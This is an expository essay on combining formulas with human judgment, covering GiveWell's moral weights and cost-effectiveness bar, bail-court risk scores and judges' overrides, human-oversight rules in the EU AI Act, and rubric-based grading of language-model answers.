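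Researchers then adjust the estimate for whether a study's results will hold in another country, and whether a government or another donor would have paid anyway. Some of these adjustments are guesses. Arjmand explains in *How we work, #1* that GiveWell added 25 per cent to its estimate for one vaccination programme because vaccinated children also protect others, and calls the figure very speculative. An increase of that size would raise a score from 8 to 10.

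The researchers compare the result with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $330 for each doubling. Since May 2026 the funding bar has been six times the benchmark, or 0.018 units per dollar. A programme whose only effect was to prevent deaths among children aged one to four could therefore spend up to 127 / 0.018, or about $7,060, per death averted. At ten times the benchmark, the limit would be about $4,230. GiveWell may lower the bar when it expects more money and raise it when it expects less, so the most it will pay to save a life depends partly on how much it expects donors to give.

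### Whose weights they are

In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave comparisons between different kinds of benefit to its donors, and hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value. By 2017 it was combining weights that its staff had chosen individually. In early 2019 the combined weights assigned 48 units of value to averting a child's death and 85 to averting an adult's. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights could change when employees left.

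GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people living in poverty. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes how 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya chose between programmes that save lives and programmes that give cash. They placed more value on saving lives, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had, and they valued young children's lives more than adults'. GiveWell set both weights to 100. It then adjusted them by age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, because the survey in Africa had too little detail on age. The current weights mix the views of recipients, staff and donors, and GiveWell decides how to combine them. It calls this approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale.

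About 38 per cent of the people IDinsight surveyed chose to save children's lives at every amount of cash the other programme offered, up to $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025). Taking their answers literally would push the weight on a child's life far above 100. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question or wanted to avoid seeming callous, but others may have meant what they said.

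IDinsight tried again in Kenya and India in 2025, adding comprehension tests, time to think, and rewards designed to encourage honest answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that these changes did not make the answers more consistent. Roughly a quarter of respondents still said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers, and many of them cited a moral principle as their reason. IDinsight found the similarity to the earlier results reassuring, but the results would also be similar if both surveys had misled people in the same way.

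Before the pilots, GiveWell's staff forecast a 15 per cent chance that a full new survey, if they funded one, would change the ratio between a young child's life and a doubling of consumption by more than half. They may have expected people to give similar answers, or expected to discount surprising ones.

### A grant for vaccinations in Nigeria

In 2020 GiveWell gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their babies for vaccination. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a webinar, reports that researchers expected the grant to avert about 4,000 deaths. With 116 units per death, the weight for under-fives in the malaria spreadsheet, today's figures give:

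4,000 × 116 = 464,000 units

464,000 / 17,000,000 = 0.0273 units per dollar

0.0273 / 0.003 = 9.1 times the benchmark

This counts only the benefit of lives saved, and the weights used in 2020 were slightly different. With the staff's earlier weight of 48, the same grant scores 3.8, below today's bar of 6.

GiveWell later concluded that the grant had averted about 8,000 deaths, which doubles the score to 18.2. The main reason was that enrolling a child had cost about half the expected $40, because the programme had grown, its managers had found savings, and Nigeria's currency had lost value against the dollar. Alex Cohen, who leads GiveWell's reviews of its own research, recalled that the original estimate was close to the bar and said that turning the grant down would have been a mistake. But the figure of 8,000 is also an estimate, because researchers extrapolated the effect on deaths from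 older evidence instead of running a new trial.

Another grant, for chlorine dispensers beside the places where people collect water, did much worse than expected. GiveWell had assumed that about half of the people would use them, but only about a sixth did. The charity's monitoring had missed this, apparently because its staff departed from the written procedure when choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell noticed only because it had funded a separate study that covered some of the same areas.

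Two other grants performed roughly as predicted. One paid for a distribution of mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where researchers compared children born just before and just after the nets arrived. The fall in deaths was close to the 25 per cent they had assumed in their model. This check was stronger than those on the other grants because it used data on actual deaths.

### Why a high estimate deserves a discount

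GiveWell (2017) reports that in 2011 it investigated a published estimate of the kind it had relied on and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a general argument for caution in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. They start from an idea of how good restaurants usually are, which statisticians call a prior, and three reviews are too little evidence to justify changing it much.

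If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the best combined figure is an average in which each is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

combined = (prior / variance of prior + estimate / variance of error) / (1 / variance of prior + 1 / variance of error)

Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a spreadsheet gives 10 for a new charity. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9:

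(1/1 + 10/9) / (1/1 + 1/9) = 1.9

With an error of 1, an estimate of 10 gives a result of (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. A charity with an estimate of 4 and an error of 0.5 gets 3.4, which is higher than the result for the charity with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3. A donor who simply picked the highest estimate would choose the charity with the estimate of 10.

Karnofsky thinks cautious people often get the discount wrong by cutting every doubtful estimate by some round percentage. He argues that the discount should depend on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has a standard error of X. Combining the two gives an estimate of X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 then falls to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up with the lower estimate.

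The philosopher Toby Ord, who had helped start a rival group of donors, agreed in a comment that people should discount rough estimates. But he disputed using a bell curve for extreme claims. If astonishing successes are more common than a bell curve implies, people should discount astonishing estimates less.

The prior is also difficult to choose. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed this was among the best 5 per cent of charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost of saving a life is about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, it is about $260, and nobody had data to decide between these assumptions.

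Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely make the adjustment with a formula. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could list, so a prior built only from what he could name and justify might be less accurate. He admitted that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want, and that outsiders can check a formula for fairness more easily. He hoped that stating his intuitions openly would let others challenge them. This openness still protects outsiders less than a formula does, because they can dispute his conclusion but can't find the step where he went wrong.

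### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky distinguished two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, uses a best guess at every step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person works out what to do from each of several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones.

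He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that funds research into colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each and then applies discounts. She halves the vaccine figure twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space figure by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it. Even after these discounts, the space charity wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and someone who imagines trillions of future people can easily reach that.

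A cluster thinker may do the same calculation, but she treats it as one consideration among several. She also notes that experts favour the vaccine charity, that it seems better run and that similar charities have done well in the past. She trusts these points more than the calculation about space, so she chooses the vaccines. It makes little difference to her whether the uncertain calculation favours space by a factor of 10 or 100,000. Like the designers of Welfare Quality, she limits how far a high score on one criterion can make up for low scores on others.

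Karnofsky's main argument is that one missing or mistaken step can make a long chain of estimates go badly wrong, whereas several independent perspectives are unlikely to share the same mistake. He also cites successful forecasters, who tend to combine several models and to worry when their own view differs greatly from other people's. But cluster thinking can lead people to discard a true and important conclusion because it is unfamiliar. It would have led them to reject the case for an unpopular moral cause made long before the experts agreed. Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes assumptions visible and lets surprising conclusions emerge, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice.

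At the time, GiveWell rated charities on several criteria instead of converting everything into one measure. Its spreadsheets now convert most benefits into one measure, so staff use what remains of cluster thinking mainly after the calculation, when they decide how far to trust the result.

### How the decision stays with people

Staff may recommend a grant slightly below the bar if it has strengths that the model misses, or turn down one slightly above it. Arjmand adds that a small part of GiveWell's grantmaking rests mainly on qualitative reasoning. According to GiveWell (2026), research team leaders have been able to approve grants under $1 million since February 2026. Staff also use language models to look for flaws in the spreadsheets, then investigate the suggestions.

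GiveWell describes departures from the model but does not count them. The closest figure is in its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, which reports 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, made specifically to learn something. That is about one in seven of the 131 grants, and 9 per cent of the $418 million, for nearly the same period.

GiveWell made such a departure in November 2025, when it gave the cash charity GiveDirectly about $4.6 million to try three variations of its programme. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) estimates their direct benefits at four, five and six times the benchmark, at or below their bar of six. Staff approved the grant because a successful pilot might lead to a much larger programme, and they estimated the value of that option at 12 times the benchmark.

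The figure of 12 depends on judgment too. Staff estimated the chance of funding each variation afterwards, if nothing went wrong, at 60, 40 and 25 per cent. Their reasons were sensible, since only the variation given 60 per cent included a randomised trial, but nobody could look these chances up. A count of overrides would therefore miss much of what people decide. Oregon's commissioners likewise had to move fewer treatments by hand once they had built their priorities into the formula.

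In another case, a disease model estimated a heavy burden in an area where good recent surveys showed that most children were vaccinated. Staff concluded that the model's figure was probably too high and did not fund the programme. They were correcting an input that evidence contradicted, which is easier to defend than overruling a result because they disliked it.

GiveWell also records forecasts when it makes a grant. For the pilots, staff put the chance of funding the first variation further at 57 per cent, and the chances for the others at 36 and 20 per cent. Outsiders can later compare these forecasts with what happened. There is less to learn from GiveWell's reviews about grants it turned down, because a programme that was never funded has no results to examine.

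### Therapy or bed nets

GiveWell's three outcomes leave out some goods, such as autonomy, freedom from stigma and how people feel about their lives. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, wants to use how people feel about their lives to measure everything else. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposed the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, as a common unit. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* defines one WELLBY as a gain of one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction for one year.

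The institute has recommended StrongMinds, a charity that provides group therapy for depression in Africa, and the two organisations have disagreed about how it compares with charities that save lives. The comparison depends on the unit used, as an invented example shows. In it, $10,000 can either save the lives of two young children or provide therapy to 100 people. Each child would live another 60 years with an average satisfaction of 4.5. For each person treated, therapy raises satisfaction by two points for a year and prevents a year of depression of severity 0.4.

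| Unit | Two deaths averted | Therapy for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 2 × 127 = 254 | 100 × 0.4 × 2.3 = 92 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 2 | 2 × 60 × 2.5 = 300 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 4 | 2 × 60 × 0.5 = 60 | 100 × 2 = 200 |

The neutral point is the level of satisfaction at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the value of extra years of life but not the value of feeling better, so the therapy then ranks first. Nobody can find the neutral point by measuring satisfaction more accurately. A donor who adopts WELLBYs to avoid moral weights therefore still makes a moral judgment in choosing a neutral point, though a less obvious one.

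In 2023 GiveWell's researchers assessed both StrongMinds and one of GiveWell's life-saving programmes in WELLBYs, and still found StrongMinds less cost-effective. The result depends on how large and lasting they think the therapy's effects are, and on how much they value saving a life. GiveWell accepts that using life satisfaction for every outcome could produce different weights.

### When no weight is correct

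GiveWell's staff say in *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that questions such as how much health is worth compared with income have no "clear true answers". The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a possible explanation. In her view, two goods can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

Chang's argument relies on small improvements. Suppose a donor thinks hard about whether to save a young child or double the consumption of 116 people for a year, and finds neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, adding one more person to the cash programme would make it better. Yet the donor may well still find neither better with 117 people. Critics reply that the donor may not know which is better, or that "better" is too vague for there to be an answer. Chang thinks that in some cases there is nothing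 further to know, and that committing to one option then gives a person a reason they did not have before.

Parity fits part of what GiveWell does. GiveWell usually values a life at about 100 doublings, but it uses about 50 for programmes aimed at raising incomes. GiveWell (2025) calls the weights "a necessary tool, not an absolute truth", and notes that some donors, staff and recipients put a higher value on income. Suppose every weight from 50 to 116 is reasonable. With 4,000 deaths averted, the Nigerian grant then scores between 3.9 and 9.1. Today's bar is 6, so whether the grant passes depends on the weight, and someone has to commit to one. With 8,000 deaths averted, it scores between 7.8 and 18.2 and passes at every weight in the range. Someone has to commit to a weight only for grants that pass at some weights in the range and fail at others, and GiveWell could mark those grants for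 its donors.

Parity does not fit the people who refused every exchange in the surveys, because they thought one of the two goods always came first. Chang's idea of commitment also suits a person choosing her own career better than an organisation spending other people's money on strangers. If GiveWell commits to a weight of 116, a family in Malawi that had no part in that commitment may go without cash because of it.

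Some people would rather not put numbers on such things. IDinsight replies that every funder who divides a limited budget already values lives against income, only less openly. This is largely right, although a single decision doesn't reveal the exact weight a funder gives to a life. The $4,250 that GiveWell expected to spend per death averted in Nigeria would have bought about 13 doublings at the benchmark. A funder who chose the vaccinations without stating any weights would have shown only that she valued a life at more than 13 doublings.

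Unstated weights can also be inconsistent from one decision to the next. Suppose one department of a foundation saves a life instead of doubling 90 people's incomes, while another doubles 60 people's incomes instead of saving a life, and all four options cost the same. Together they save one life and double 60 incomes. If each had chosen its other option, they would have saved one life and doubled 90. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, and a believer in parity could defend both, but together they double 30 fewer incomes and save no more lives. GiveWell's two ratios carry the same risk, though anyone can see and check them.

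Publishing the weights also lets other people reject them. GiveWell offers donors a spreadsheet where they can enter their own weights and see how its top charities compare. But a published number can look more certain than it is. Cohen says staff can easily see a score of 8 as precise when the bar is 10, and forget how wide its margin of error is.

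## Judges who may overrule a risk score

In many American bail courts, a judge receives a risk score with a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Researchers can use court records to count the overrides, whereas GiveWell does not count how often its staff depart from their model. Researchers have also found ways to estimate whether the judges' overrides helped.

### What a bail score counts

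After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until her trial. The judge can release her on a promise to return, make her report to an officer, demand cash bail or keep her in jail. The decision is meant to ensure that she comes back to court, keep the public safe, and protect the liberty of a person who hasn't been convicted unless there is a good reason to take it away.

Dozens of jurisdictions use a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about her criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, her risk of missing court and her risk of a new arrest. It also adds a warning flag for violence. A second formula, which each jurisdiction sets, turns these ratings into a recommendation.

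*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this score in Utah and defines the trial's outcomes. A defendant "fails to appear" if the court issues a warrant because she missed a required date. She commits "new criminal activity" if police arrest or cite her for any offence that can carry a jail sentence.

| Aim | Indicator | What the indicator leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Return to court | A missed hearing | Why she missed it, and whether she meant to come back |
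| Public safety | A new arrest | Crimes that nobody reports or solves, and whether the person arrested was guilty |
| Liberty | None | The job, home or time with her children that she may lose in jail |

A defendant who missed her hearing because she was in hospital counts the same as one who fled the state. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so two people who behave identically can have different records. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and put more trust in studies of missed hearings, because courts record those independently of the police.

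Liberty has no indicator, and this affects how the indicators for missed hearings and new crimes work. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing or commit a crime on the street, so every detention looks like a success. Even a score that predicts both outcomes accurately doesn't establish how much risk justifies locking someone up.

### The older case for formulas

Judges may depart from the recommendation, but a long line of research in psychology suggests they should seldom do so. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did at least as well in almost all of them.

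Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula can do better than experts. In one of his examples, the ratings that a University of Oregon admissions committee gave graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding up test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them, partly because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next.

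Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Predictions made by a formula or fixed rule were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than those made by human judgment. They were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially less accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the choice of method made little difference. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring. When experts combined the evidence on applicants in their heads, their verdicts correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined it.

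Meehl also described the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. But people see such exceptions too readily. If a judge overrides a fifth of all recommendations, it is unlikely that each override rests on a fact as rare and decisive as a broken leg.

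### Learning about people who stayed in jail

Judges are hard to test in this way because outcomes exist only for the people they released. If a judge jails a defendant whom the formula would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge or the formula was right. Researchers cannot safely assume that the defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the record.

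Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Cases there reach judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can let a formula choose ten of them to jail. If 11 of the remaining 80 miss a hearing, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80, the formula chose better than the strict judge. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved.

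In their simulations, a formula could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, as Dawes had also reported, probably because a model applies a judge's habits more consistently than the judge does.

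These gains were simulated, and no judge had seen the formula. In a later analysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found that replacing those mistaken decisions with a formula's would help, but whether replacing every decision would help depends on how one weighs crime against jail.

### When judges overrode a score

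Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who were given risk scores, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's formula rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest on a six-level scale and recommended jail for those at the highest level, about 16 per cent of the total. Judges released more than half of this group and detained 12 per cent of the defendants the formula would have released. Altogether they overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations.

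A judge may override because she thinks the city should jail fewer people, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the formula at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the formula had released the same share

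Misconduct here means a missed hearing or a new arrest. To estimate the misconduct rate under the formula, the researchers again relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. They repeated this for defendants below each cut-off on the score. For those the formula recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 per cent.

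The conclusion depends heavily on these lines. Without any assumption about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines had to extend only a short distance. In a more cautious version that extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse.

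In the main analysis, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the formula, and 69 per cent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the formula. The margin of error is roughly 12 points either way for the 90 per cent figure and 28 for the 69 per cent figure, so we can be fairly confident that most judges did worse than the formula, but less confident that most did worse than a lottery.

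Of the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed a hearing or were arrested again, more than the 14.7 per cent estimated for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have lowered this misconduct rate by releasing everybody. The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

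### The judges who did better

About 10 per cent of judges improved on the formula. This was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The better judges overrode the formula about as often as their colleagues and did not differ noticeably in experience, party or legal training. The only background that mattered was police work. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

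The better and weaker judges treated the formula's inputs similarly but differed in how they used other facts. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to warnings from the officers who prepare the reports. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often ordered addiction treatment or counselling. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, although those people were no more dangerous than before.

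Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered when setting cash bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had any money. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their decisions.

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that she did worse than the formula, so the better group could include a judge with an 85 per cent chance of doing worse. The results for individual judges were also too uncertain to show reliably who was good, so a court could not use them to decide which judges may override the formula.

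### Facts outside the data

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what judges know that a formula doesn't. The researchers took 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and searched for simple rules that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions from facts such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge. About 18 per cent of the decisions fitted none of the good rules they found. The study did not look at overrides of a risk score.

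The researchers read the files for 100 of these decisions. All 100 involved an error on the form, a record from another county or a detail of the case that the database lacked. In one, a defendant with a missed hearing on his record said he had been in custody elsewhere that day. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg example, because being in custody changes the meaning of a missed hearing that the formula would have counted against him.

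However, finding an unrecorded reason does not show that it was a good one. The magistrates also applied different rules. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in her own earlier case 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger.

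For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short set of rules reproduced at least 85 per cent of decisions. But the researchers calculated this figure after removing the decisions that no rule could explain, so it overstates how formulaic the magistrates' decisions were.

### A trial in which the formula did worse

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomly chose when a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Randomisation gives stronger evidence of the effect of providing a score than a comparison of past decisions. When the judge saw the score, disagreement with the recommendations fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent, but decisions did not become more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by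 requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

The studies made different comparisons, so this result need not contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the formula ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county issued them, including the risk threshold for cash bail. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the formula recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants and the judge required it for 25 per cent. A formula can rank people well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too low, as apparently happened in Amsterdam.

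### Following the score too much or too little

Many critics worry about over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people accept a computer's advice even when other information should lead them to reject it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have found little sign of it among judges so far. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over the years. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a formula's advice.

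Recommendations can influence judges for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The economist Albright studied Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright suggests this happened because judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the formula recommended it.

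Elections may have a similar effect in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A reform meant to release more people widened the racial gap without increasing releases overall. An average rate of agreement would hide this difference in how judges treat recommendations, because they can follow a score too closely in one group of cases and too little in another.

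### What these studies do not test

Every study so far evaluates decisions by whether defendants missed hearings or were arrested. None tests whether those are the right things to predict, and neither does the older research. Dawes's formula predicted teachers' opinions of a student, and those teachers may have been wrong about who would become a good scientist. If the indicator is a poor proxy, predicting it more accurately can make matters worse, as with the hospital model that predicted costs instead of illness.

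This limit matters less than usual in the mid-Atlantic city, because judges there may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Most of them did badly by that standard. But the standard is set by law, and under it a judge who jailed fewer parents of small children would count as unskilled if a few more hearings were missed as a result.

Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score also does not show how bail would change the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest if the judge releases them without bail. Bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10 per cent and leave the second's at 30, so it would help only in the first case, even though their scores are identical. Whether bail is worth demanding even there depends on a value judgment about how bad it is compared with a new arrest. The reduction of 20 percentage points justifies bail if demanding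 it is a tenth as bad as an arrest, but not if it is a quarter as bad.

The Utah trial shows how much such judgments can matter. Among defendants whom the formula would have released without bail, judges demanded cash from about 80 per cent when they had not seen the score and about 72 per cent when they had. Imai and colleagues compared the decisions using different weights for the harms of bail, new arrests and needless jailing. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the wider the range of other weights under which decisions made with the score were better. Other weights left the comparison unclear, so the trial could not show that the score was good or bad until someone decided which harms count and how much.

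### Ways to keep the judgment and reduce the mistakes

One approach is to delay the overall judgment. In the mid-1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to place recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted very little. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before starting the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

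Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old impressions had. To his surprise, the interviewers' closing intuition did about as well as the sum. This suggests that intuition becomes more useful once someone has looked at the parts separately. But the evidence is his recollection of a before-and-after comparison, and it does not show that the intuition improved on the sum.

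Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) turned the idea into the "mediating assessments protocol" in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Decision-makers first agree on a few separate questions, answer each from the facts without regard to the others, and discuss the final choice only after answering them all. A bail judge might separately rate the reasons for earlier missed hearings, the danger to a particular victim and the defendant's ties to the area. The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from research on structured job interviews, which predict performance better than unstructured ones. This is reasonable support for using it in similar tasks such as choosing staff, but weaker support for using it in bail decisions, where a judge may have only a few minutes.

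Courts can also require written reasons. In Harris County, magistrates write down the reasons and evidence for each bail decision, and Manchanda and colleagues needed those notes to discover why their rules failed. In one case, the magistrate's notes gave reasons against release, but the database recorded a release because someone had ticked the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. Written reasons clearly help outsiders find errors. Whether they improve judges' decisions is less certain, and they can become another form of empty compliance if judges copy the same legal phrases into every file.

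Requiring a supervisor's approval does not guarantee sound overrides either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's consent. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The procedure limited how many overrides they recommended but, if these were errors, did not stop them from mostly favouring detention.

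A third practice is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three ways to make people think before accepting a computer's suggestion. In an online experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with only explaining the advice, but participants liked them least. The tasks were about the nutritional content of meals, so the result may not apply to judges. A judge who has already decided may also find it harder to change her mind when the score is right. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not decide first, because they received the score and the facts of the case in the same report.

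### Human oversight as a legal duty

Two state supreme courts have allowed risk scores in sentencing, treating the judge's discretion as the safeguard. Indiana's court said in 2010 that it trusted trial judges to give such tools "proper consideration and appropriate weight". Wisconsin's court acknowledged in 2016 that COMPAS, a commercial score, was imperfect, but allowed it as long as judges used their discretion in each case.

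Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, discusses both rulings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 such policies and found the same assumption in many of them. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at telling good advice from bad. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency can point to the overseer, the vendor can say that its product only advises, and the overseer gets the blame for a system she did not choose and cannot repair. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

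The bail studies support his first objection only in part. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the formula's decisions worse, but the judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the formula would have. His second objection holds in both places, because even a judge who overrides wisely can only correct individual recommendations. She cannot add liberty to the outcomes that the score predicts, and she may never learn that the threshold is too low.

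Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for assessing whether a person will reoffend and for deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

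Article 14 goes further than the American rulings because it covers how people oversee a system as well as whether they have the last word. But it does not require anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions. An authority could comply by training its staff and giving them a button to reject the output, even if they mostly rejected the output when it was right.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

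## Written criteria for grading the output of language models

A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers can't have people read every answer if the chatbot is widely used. Instead, its developers usually list what a good answer contains and have a second language model check thousands of answers against the list. The list is called a rubric, and the model that applies it is called a grader or a judge.

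### From a reader's note to a score

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz shows how one item on such a list is written. In her example, a person reads several systems' answers about the growing demand for avocados, without seeing the systems' names, and highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry. She adds a short note on why it matters. A language model then turns the note into a question about how the rising demand has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico.

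She can edit the question, and she classifies it as must have, should have or avoid. The grader looks for the point in every answer and grades the answer from 1 (only touches on the topic) to 5 (covers the point fully). An answer that mentions criminal groups and the killing of politicians gets a 4.

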